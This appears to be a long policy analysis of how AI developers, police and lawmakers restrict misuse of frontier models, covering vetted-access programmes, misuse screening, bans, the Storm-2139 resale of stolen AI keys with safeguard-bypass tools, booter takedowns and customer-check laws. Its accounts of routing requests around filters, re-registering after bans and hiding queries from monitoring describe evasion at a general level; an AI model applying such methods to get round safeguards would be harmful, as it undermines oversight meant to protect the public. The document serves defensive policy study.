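Individuals and organisations can apply to OpenAI's scheme, and *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists identity, intended use and risk among the factors the company considers when deciding whom to approve. OpenAI monitors approved users for misuse. A model can't determine who owns a server from its web address, and OpenAI says it will need more confidence about which systems users are targeting, and whether the owners have agreed, before it broadens access.

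In April 2025, Google offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental model built for security work, free of charge to selected organisations and professionals for research.

Approval for security work doesn't give users access to a model's biology abilities. Anthropic's public Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. Scientists who want stronger abilities in these fields must apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and it considers their biosafety and security controls.

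Checking a user's identity and institution can confirm that they are a real scientist at a real laboratory, but it may not show what their research is for. In 2026 Anthropic found that working scientists in regions where it does not offer Claude were using the model for research on dangerous viruses and toxins, some of it connected to state programmes. Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm. Similar work can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, and the scientists themselves may not know which their employer wants. The threat report gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme in which most of the thousands of researchers thought their work was basic or defensive.

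### The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that a handful of outsiders in a private online forum had used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on its first day. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documents it had seen. The group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cyberattacks, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of the story, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026).

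Anthropic confirmed only that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a supplier's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online group had got in, China already had too. He gave no evidence for this, but he made a stronger point about the number of people with access. Quiroz-Gutierrez put the number of companies with access at about 40, which Lindner thought probably meant thousands of people. An attacker could trick or bribe any of them, or any contractor who supports them.

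Bloomberg's account also raises doubts about monitoring. If the account is right, the group used one of the most closely guarded models in the world for two weeks and still had access when the story appeared.

### Screening a billion users

Automated filters screen the exchanges of everyone who gets past the earlier checks, and can block an exchange or flag it for a person to review. In May 2026, for example, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The block led to an investigation, which found a platform giving scientists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude.

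Some harm isn't visible in any single exchange. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app. Only someone who knew the studio advertised its service as fully human could tell the conversations were fraudulent.

Screening is also difficult because malicious users are so rare that even an accurate screen can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a service has a billion users, of whom 10,000 are malicious, and its screen catches 99 per cent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 9,900 malicious users and about a million innocent ones, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. Reviewing each flag for five minutes would take about 84,000 hours, or a year's work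 for 42 people.

The company can add a second check that examines only the flagged users, and a third that examines only those the second also flags. Suppose each of these two checks correctly flags 90 per cent of the malicious users it examines and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones.

| Group and checks | Malicious users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
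|---|---|---|---|
| A billion users, one screen | 9,900 | About 1,000,000 | 1% |
| The same users after a second check | 8,910 | About 10,000 | 47% |
| The same users after a third check | 8,019 | About 100 | 99% |
| 5,000 vetted users including one thief, first screen only | 1 | 5 | 17% |

The extra checks nearly eliminate false accusations, but they also let more malicious users escape. Of the 10,000 malicious users, 100 remain unflagged after the first screen and 1,981 after the third.

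The calculation also assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes. If all three examine the same text and the first misclassifies a security researcher's request, the others probably will too. A second check helps more if it uses different evidence, such as how the customer paid or whether the account shares an address with banned accounts.

With 5,000 vetted users, the screen is no more accurate and most of its flags are still wrong, but it raises only six, so a person can investigate them all. The developer also knows who each customer is and can ask what the work was for. In practice the screen would raise more false flags here, because authorised attack testing looks like an attack. Even if it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of these users, there would be 500 cases to investigate instead of a million.

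A developer can also reduce the harm done by wrongly flagging a user. Fable's filters usually give flagged users an answer from a weaker model instead of banning them, which would be intolerable if it happened to a million innocent people. On one test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. Anthropic attributes the difference to Fable's safeguards, so the filters did not worsen the results on most of those tasks, but they do much more harm to a biologist whose whole field is blocked.

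### Bans, and the people who return

Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. It banned 1.45 million in the second half, according to a blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*. Users appealed against about 5 per cent of the bans in the first period and 4 per cent in the second, and roughly 3 per cent of the appeals succeeded in each. These figures don't measure how many bans were mistaken, because most banned users never appealed and Anthropic judged the appeals itself. They also count accounts rather than people, and one operator can hold thousands of accounts.

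The covert platform for scientists shows that a ban can do little to stop a determined operator. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay network and told the authorities. The operator was back within days, and within weeks it was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform.

Distillation also continued after Anthropic banned one pool of accounts it linked to Alibaba, as the traffic moved to a second pool. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in that campaign between May and July 2026, compared with a total of 16 million in the three campaigns it had disclosed in February.

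Blocking has had a clearer effect than banning, though it sometimes sends people elsewhere. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. The scientists' platform began sending sensitive questions to models less likely to refuse. A researcher working on bird flu used two of Anthropic's weakest models, which the company estimates gave mainly clerical help. The safeguards on the stronger models seem to have limited the help the researcher got, though they didn't stop the research.

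Apart from Z.ai's attempt, Anthropic reported no misuse of Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the report describes selected cases that the company detected, and a user who hid well enough would not appear in it. Fable was also available for less than three months of that period. Anthropic's April statement about Mythos Preview referred to someone else's claim, not to a discovery of its own.

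Some businesses have zero data retention contracts, under which Anthropic deletes their requests immediately and so has nothing to examine. This protects trade secrets and patients' records, but the scientists' platform used the same arrangement to hide what its customers were asking. Anthropic now keeps requests to Mythos for 30 days by default, with exceptions for some existing customers. It is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that combines automated monitoring with zero data retention (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). The requests stay on servers that the customer controls, where Anthropic's software can check them.

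### What the checks cost legitimate users

Some users who were told about the identity checks worried that Anthropic would store their documents and use them for other purposes. Anthropic says that it doesn't train models on the documents and that an outside company, Persona, holds the images. Someone could still steal those images of passports and faces. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at a supplier might have exposed the identity photos of about 70,000 users.

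Small firms have more trouble proving they are legitimate than large ones. A security-testing firm with no accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw can apply for Red Team Access only if it has been in business for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. A start-up cannot yet get approval for a product that lets its customers query the model with these abilities unlocked.

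Foreign applicants face additional obstacles. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers whether local law could force an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police. These precautions against diversion are reasonable, but they can exclude a competent defender because of its government or clients. The US government also takes part in reviewing the top tier, which may worry a foreign electricity company that has to describe its weaknesses to apply.

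Defenders who are refused access or still waiting for it have to work with weaker tools, while some attackers use downloadable models that need nobody's approval. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber abilities, but Project Glasswing had about 200 members at the time. Approved defenders can also lose access. When Anthropic turned off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the government's order that month, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the security industry.

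One member, Mozilla, said in April that it had used its early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. The fixes protected everyone who installed the update, including people who could never have qualified for the model. Anthropic has also begun offering Mythos inside security tools that defenders already use, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. A hospital can benefit from such a tool without its own testing team.

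Selective access also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says that AI companies have become a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because competitive advantage now comes from access to models as well as from talent, data and infrastructure. Glasswing's launch partners included the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which got Mythos Preview before most of their rivals. Anthropic also sells its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, so it competes with some of the firms whose applications for access it judges.

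In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to run large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body would have no product to sell, but it would need the developers' records to see how approved customers were using the models. For now, applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic also decides on the new application.

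## Action against sellers, and duties on companies to check their customers

When an AI company bans a reseller's accounts, the reseller can open or steal more. Courts and police can seize the reseller's website, identify the people behind it and sometimes arrest them. Lawmakers can require legitimate businesses, such as cloud companies and AI developers, to check who their customers are and report serious incidents.

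### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they belonged to a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how members collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to get into accounts with AI services, and resold the access. These services included Azure OpenAI, which gives Microsoft's cloud customers access to OpenAI's models. TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes* reports that members abused API keys.

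Storm-2139 was an LLMjacking business that also supplied a way around the models' safeguards. Some members wrote tools for this, and others adapted them and sold them at several levels of service. Customers used them mainly to make sexual images, often of celebrities who had not consented.

Microsoft filed its complaint under seal, which kept it secret while the company acted. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the network depended on, and Microsoft had a collection of code removed from the software-sharing site GitHub. The court unsealed the complaint in mid-January 2025, according to *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

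Some members of the network then published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, while others apparently emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. One email described a server that passed on requests for more than 3,500 users. That would be many more than the few hundred who paid for the criminal chatbot whose code leaked, but the sender may have exaggerated to get a rival into trouble.

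On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two people in Illinois and Florida to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and said it was preparing to refer suspects to police in the United States and abroad. No arrests in the case seem to have been reported since.

Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the group and deterred its members. The emails support the claim that members were frightened, but Microsoft did not publish how many stolen keys were in use before and after the seizure. The wider trade survived, since Google was describing mixers with subscription plans by late 2026.

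Microsoft used a similar method in September 2025 against RaccoonO365, a phishing service that had begun advertising an AI feature. A court allowed Microsoft to seize 338 websites, and in December Nigerian police arrested three suspects, including the alleged developer. Arrests of people who mainly sell access to AI still seem rare.

### What takedowns achieved in older markets

Nobody seems to have measured how shutting down a seller affects criminal use of AI. Researchers have measured how shutdowns affect the use of "booters", websites that flood a target with internet traffic until it goes offline. A booter typically costs $10 to $20 a month. Like a criminal chatbot, it serves people with little skill, and many booters resell capacity from a larger one.

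*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared police actions with the number of attacks each week. It used almost five years of records from decoy machines that attackers had tried to use, and the running totals that booters publish to attract customers. Its model predicted weekly attacks from the long-term trend, the time of year and whether police had recently acted.

log(expected attacks) = baseline + trend + season + effect of the action

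An FBI operation in December 2018 had an estimated effect of −0.393. Since e^(−0.393) is about 0.675, attacks were roughly 32 per cent below the number expected from the trend and season. The reduction lasted ten weeks, so the operation prevented about as many attacks as would normally occur in 3.2 weeks (0.32 × 10).

The table adds two later rounds of seizures, which *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied with similar methods. The last column shows the size of each reduction multiplied by how long it lasted.

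| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Normal weeks of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Man sentenced over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police seize Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing of a Mirai author and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
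| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks | At most 2.4 |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear effect | – | – |

Mirai was software for taking control of other people's devices and using them in such attacks.

These estimates may be somewhat too high. Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks fell below their model's prediction and then matched those periods to known events, so they could more easily mistake a coincidence for an effect. They found no consistent effect from court cases. Vu and colleagues also warn that attacks often fall around Christmas, when the December 2022 seizures took place.

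Differences between countries make it more likely that police action caused at least some of the reductions. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell significantly in the United States and several European countries but not in Russia, where operators have less reason to fear extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 per cent, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

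Vu and colleagues also tracked what happened to the seized businesses. The December 2022 operation closed 48 booters, about half of those operating. Twenty-five of the 48 came back, typically within 19 hours and usually under almost the same name. The second operation hit 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned.

The seized booters that returned on new sites received 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than before. But the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. The two largest booters, which reported more than half of all attacks, had survived both operations, and smaller newcomers accounted for much of the recovery. A seizure can therefore ruin a seller while its customers soon find the same service elsewhere.

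The longest reduction came after HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum, closed the section where booters were advertised. It did so after a telephone call between its owner and an FBI agent. Closing one Telegram channel would probably do less, because a criminal chatbot's seller can advertise in many channels at once.

Payment companies can also reduce sales. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 per cent of the customers who had paid vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. That suggests many casual buyers give up if paying becomes inconvenient. Sellers of criminal chatbots already take cryptocurrency, so they have probably lost those buyers, but some resellers of AI access still accept PayPal.

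From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets continued to rise. Vu and colleagues put the cost at only a few thousand pounds. Similar advertisements might discourage curious teenagers from buying WormGPT, but they would be unlikely to deter professional extortionists.

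### Making sellers and buyers distrust one another

In 2017 the FBI and Dutch police tried to damage the trust that dark-web markets depend on, in a joint effort called Operation Bayonet. The FBI closed AlphaBay, the largest market, in early July without saying it was responsible. Many users moved to a smaller market called Hansa, which Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days, turned off the encryption of private messages and collected information about its users. They then closed it and announced what they had done.

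van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, studied where sellers went next. They collected the names of all 220 sellers who joined the forum of another market, Dream Market, between 1 July and 1 September 2017. Using a search engine for dark-web markets, they looked for earlier accounts with the same username or PGP key, a cryptographic key that lets a seller prove their identity to old customers.

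Van Wegberg and Verburgh traced 131 of the 220 arrivals to AlphaBay, Hansa or both. About half of the 220 came from AlphaBay alone, and only 2 per cent from Hansa alone. (One sentence in the paper gives 40 per cent for AlphaBay, but the paper's chart and the count of 131 both imply 50.) The other 89 had no visible history. Their number grew just after the Hansa announcement, when traceable arrivals levelled off, so van Wegberg and Verburgh suspect that many were established sellers who had abandoned their names and reputations.

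This would be a real loss, because a dark-web seller's reputation can take years to build. But some of the 89 may have been new to the business. Hansa was also much smaller than AlphaBay, so fewer sellers would probably have come from it whatever the police did. Even among the 131 whom the researchers traced, two-thirds had kept both their username and their key. The study covers only two months, too short a period to show whether the newcomers rebuilt their businesses.

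Another study, *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets*, found that sellers of stolen data moved between markets in much the same way before and after a police operation. The trade in stolen data resembles the sale of stolen AI keys more closely than the drug trade does.

Sellers of criminal AI may have less reputation to lose, since several unrelated groups already use the WormGPT name. But their customers have more reason to fear a shop secretly run by the police, because a fake chatbot could record what they type about the crimes they are planning.

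The National Crime Agency ran fake booters around the December 2022 seizures. People who registered received a warning, and police visited a few of them. The sites attracted about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest faded within about a week of its peak. A fake chatbot would raise harder legal questions if it gave customers working malware to keep up the pretence.

### Why access to AI can be easier to cut off

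A booter sends its attacks through badly configured or infected machines that belong to thousands of strangers. Nobody can switch them all off, so police seize the booter's web address, and its operator buys another. A reseller of Claude or GPT, by contrast, depends on a company that can cut off its access. Google disabled the accounts behind Xanthorox without having to find the seller or persuade a court in another country.

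Police can help AI companies revoke stolen keys more thoroughly. Officers who seize a mixer's server may find the keys stored on it, and the companies could then revoke all of them at once. Evidence from the booter market suggests that this could affect many shops. Vu and colleagues found that ten suppliers handled 97 per cent of the automated requests reaching the seized sites. The takedown of Webstresser also seems to have put several smaller booters out of business, because they had bought their capacity from it.

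The disruption would last only until the sellers found more keys. OpenAI did longer-lasting damage to criminal chatbots by retiring old models, but a company cannot retire its best model whenever someone resells access to it.

A seller using an open-weight model has no supplier who can cut off access to it. Police can seize the rented server, but the seller can put another copy of the model on a new one. Such a takedown is no more permanent than the seizure of a booter, unless the police also arrest the operator.

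Even a successful takedown of a reseller does little to stop a terrorist group that needs a model only once. The booter studies measured the total number of attacks, most of which were minor. If 30 per cent fewer people used stolen access, that would prevent a good deal of fraud, but a determined group could be among the remaining 70 per cent.

### Know-your-customer checks for cloud companies

Banks have to identify their customers, find out who owns the companies they serve and report suspicious transactions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for businesses that rent out computing power. It argued that these businesses are well placed to notice somebody training a powerful model, because training needs thousands of chips and most developers rent them.

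Under one proposal, the US government would set a threshold for the total number of calculations a customer can buy before checks begin. Cloud companies already count chip-hours to bill customers, so they could estimate this total without looking at a customer's data. They would watch a customer more closely as it reached, for example, 50 and then 80 per cent of the threshold.

Before crossing the threshold, the customer would have to provide its registration documents, the names of its directors and of anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it, and a general description of the project. The cloud company would check these against government lists, report high-risk customers to the US Commerce Department and refuse service where the law required it.

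Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold near the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. Only a handful of developers would have needed checking at that level in 2023, and criminals would have been far below it. A single eight-GPU server can run a trillion-parameter model, but it would take about 200 years to perform that many calculations.

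Egan and Heim limited their proposal to developing models and left running them for later work, so it was not meant to cover such a server. The threshold would also miss some development that matters to criminals. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 took less than a third as much computing to train as GPT-4. Egan and Heim expected training to become more efficient and wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly, but a lower threshold would cover more customers who pose no danger.

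Customers could also try to stay under the threshold by splitting a job among several accounts or cloud companies. When US law made banks report cash transactions over $10,000, people began breaking large sums into smaller deposits, and Congress eventually made that a crime in itself. Cloud companies would have to compare records to spot a customer buying from several of them, and they might need legal protection to do so because competition law restricts what rivals can share.

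A large training run is harder to split than a bank deposit, because the chips exchange data constantly and work best in one closely connected cluster. A group that only wants to run a model does not need to split anything.

### The 2024 proposal and the 2026 rule

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule. According to the law firm Blank Rome, American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to set up a programme to verify customers' identities. The companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and Commerce could restrict access for particular foreign people or places.

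The identity checks would have applied to any amount of computing, even a single server rented by someone abroad. They would have been weak against criminals in the United States, because the rule was about foreign customers. A foreign criminal could also have avoided the checks by using a stolen American account or a cloud company with no American connection.

The proposal rested on two presidential orders, a 2021 order about foreign cyberattacks and President Biden's 2023 order on AI, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025. A March 2026 notice on GovInfo still lists the 2021 order among the government's measures against foreign cyberattacks, so Commerce probably still has a legal basis for the identity checks.

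As far as is publicly known, it has not used that basis to finalize the rule. The AGORA database of AI laws still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

In November 2026 Commerce instead adopted a narrower rule under its export powers. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on chip exports. Since 19 November, advanced chips have needed a licence if they are used in a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

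The rule closes part of the remote-access gap that Chinese developers had used in places such as Malaysia, and gives data centres a strong reason to find out who owns their customers. It does much less to stop criminals, who may live in any country, belong to no company and need only a few chips.

| Scheme | Who checks or reports | Whose use it covers | Threshold | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
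| Egan and Heim's proposal, 2023 | Cloud companies | Developers of the largest models | About the computing used for GPT-4 | Running a finished model; splitting jobs; using a foreign cloud |
| US proposal, January 2024 | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Foreign customers | None for identity checks; large models for reports | Stolen or false American identities; other countries' clouds |
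| US rule, November 2026 | In effect, chip exporters and data centres | Companies based in embargoed countries or Macau, and their subsidiaries | "Significant" computing | Small jobs; hidden ownership; customers based elsewhere |

### Checks on people who use a model

A law could require AI developers to verify anyone who wants access to a model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this voluntarily, but a rejected applicant can try a company with looser rules. A common legal standard would remove that option among the companies it covered, and could let them warn one another about people they had banned.

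The threshold would be as hard to choose as it is for cloud computing. If it were based on how much a customer used the model, people copying the model could spread their requests over thousands of accounts, as they have already done with Claude. A limit low enough to catch them would also catch many ordinary programmers. A threshold based on what the customer wants the model to do would avoid this, because a customer could request a million translations without approval but would need it after one request for help with an exploit.

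Resellers need separate treatment because verifying a relay's owner does not identify its users. The 2024 cloud proposal addressed this by requiring foreign resellers to carry out the same checks as the cloud companies. A relay that sells to people in banned regions would not intend to comply, but the duty would give a developer clear grounds to close the relay's account and might make the relay's owner liable.

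Lawmakers could instead require cloud companies to offer hard spending caps and short-lived credentials by default. These would reduce what a thief can take with a verified customer's key, without requiring companies to collect identity documents.

### What state and European laws require of developers

Recent laws on frontier AI mostly make developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

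Those companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft by outsiders or employees, and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These kinds include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Most fraud and ransomware attacks cause far less harm than this.

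New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar and take effect at the start of 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state. An auditor could check whether a company limits access to its weights as its framework describes, which an outsider cannot do by reading the framework.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025.

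| | Incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious security breach such as stolen weights | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

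The EU code is more demanding about theft. A company that signs it must say which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. That roughly matches RAND's SL3. The code exempts models weaker than one whose weights anyone can already download, for much the same reason the AI Diffusion Rule did.

California law counts theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, as a reportable critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A gang could steal a frontier model and keep it for a year without anyone having to report it under that part of the law. By the time someone was hurt, the authorities would have lost the chance to warn others or look for the copy.

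Misuse of ordinary accounts is even less likely to be reportable in California. The outsiders who reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor did not have its weights, and nobody was hurt. A mixer running on hundreds of stolen keys would not normally qualify either, even if the keys' owners lost a lot of money.

None of these laws requires a developer to verify all its customers. The EU code mentions limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard, so companies can decide whether to use it.

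The laws are most useful against the theft of weights, because they push a few large developers to describe and improve their security. They do little about criminal chatbots, whose sellers have not trained a frontier model, or about keys stolen, as most are, from the AI companies' customers. They don't require developers to detect distillation. They cover open-weight models only if the developer is large enough and within reach of the law, and Kimi K2.5's estimated training compute is below both the Californian and the European thresholds.

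### Objections to customer checks

Checking customers could be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies in the United States spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. In a law firm's guide, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned that the 2024 cloud proposal could be burdensome. The proposal defined cloud services broadly enough to include companies that translate web addresses or deliver web pages faster, which have little to do with running AI.

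Egan and Heim reply that their own scheme would be cheap because it covers so few customers, most of whom already negotiate large contracts with a sales team. That argument is convincing for frontier training, but it doesn't extend to criminals renting a single server, because a threshold low enough to catch them would also cover thousands of universities, start-ups and hobbyists. A rule limited to servers with powerful AI chips would at least leave out ordinary web hosting.

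Companies would also need a reason to comply. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty and reports increased sharply. A cloud company that earns more from a suspicious customer than it risks in fines may not check the customer's documents carefully.

Privacy is a stronger objection to checks on small customers. A cloud company can measure how much computing a customer buys without seeing what it is for, which is why Egan and Heim's scheme needs little surveillance. But a criminal chatbot running on eight chips looks much like a medical one. To tell them apart, the company would have to inspect the customer's software or requests, and some cloud services now use hardware designed to prevent that. Hospitals and law firms buy those services because nobody else can read their data.

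Strict rules could also send customers abroad. Egan and Heim accept that an American scheme would lose influence over time if other countries did not join. They propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with enough power for a large training run, most of them owned by American companies. Rules set by a few governments could therefore cover much of frontier training, especially if those governments also controlled the supply of chips.

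Customer checks could not cover every place with an eight-chip server, and some attackers don't rent one. The espionage group that Google calls UNC6508 is suspected of running an open model inside its victims' cloud accounts. A cloud company that checked the customer would have found a genuine research organisation.

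## How long restrictions can delay the spread of a capability

A group that cannot get a dangerous capability this year may be able to get it next year. The value of a restriction therefore depends on how long it delays the group, and on what defenders do in the meantime.

### Why the same capability gets cheaper

In 2017, training a program to recognise photographs with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give two reasons for such falls. Newer chips do more calculations per dollar, and better training methods need fewer calculations to get the same result. In their notation, an investment of i dollars gives a model with performance

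p = fₐ(fₕ(i)),

where fₕ converts dollars into calculations and fₐ converts calculations into performance. Both improve over time.

As AI development becomes more efficient, the price of any given level of performance falls, so more people can afford it (the "access effect"). The same money also buys a better model, so the richest developers can stay ahead (the "performance effect"). Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers will usually be the first to discover a dangerous capability, and that smaller ones will be able to reproduce it later.

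The leading developers' advantage protects others only if somebody uses their better models to improve defences. A group that wants to break into a hospital's network needs only a model good enough to beat that hospital's defences, even if much better models exist by the time the group gets it.

The access effect leads to a simple formula. If training a model with some capability costs C today and the cost halves every h months, it will be C × 2^(−t/h) after t months. Someone with a budget of B can afford the model once the cost has fallen to B, which happens after

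t = h × log₂(C/B) months.

Suppose the model costs $100 million and the group has $1 million, roughly what RAND assumed a leading criminal group could spend on one operation. The cost has to fall a hundredfold, or about 6.6 halvings, before the group can afford the model. If the cost halves every eight months, the group waits about 53 months. If it halves every four months, the wait is about 27 months.

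The older of these rates is close to an estimate that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites for language models from 2012 to 2023. More recent estimates are higher. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the computing needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold a year, and in early 2026 Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of about tenfold. The highest estimate here is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict limits on AI development.

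| Estimate | Fall in computing needed each year | Halving time (h) | Wait for the group with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 56 months |
| Epoch AI's earlier analysis | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 31 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 24 months |
| Low end of Epoch AI's 80 per cent range | 2-fold | 12 months | 80 months |
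| High end of that range | 50-fold | 2.1 months | 14 months |
| MIRI | About 60-fold | 2 months | 14 months |

These rates don't account for chips getting cheaper. If chips also do about 1.3 times as many calculations per dollar each year, the wait based on Epoch AI's best guess falls from 24 months to just under 22.

Epoch AI's essay calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, and the estimates assume that everyone benefits equally from better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on that assumption. It attributes most of the gain from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help large training runs far more than small ones. The first was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The second was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

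A hobbyist would therefore probably wait longer than the formula predicts. The group with $1 million is less affected, because at 2025 rental prices it could pay for roughly 5 × 10²³ calculations, enough to benefit from both changes. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better methods eventually stop helping anyone who doesn't also buy more computing. In that case, some groups would never reach the capability by training a model themselves.

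Another part of the fall probably comes from better training data, including answers from stronger models. In an early example of this method, called distillation, researchers kept 97 per cent of a language model's abilities while using 3 per cent of the computing. So a capability may get cheaper partly because others can copy it from a model that already has it. If developers could prevent distillation, they might slow the fall in cost for everyone else.

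Controls that only raise the price of computing gain little time. If the cost of a capability falls tenfold a year, a control that makes chips ten times more expensive for a group delays that group by one year. Doubling the price delays it by less than four months.

### What an open release does to the wait

The formula applies only if the group has to train its own model. Once a developer publishes a model with the same capability, the group can download it instead. The best open models have recently been about four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability, so the group with $1 million would wait that long instead of 24 months.

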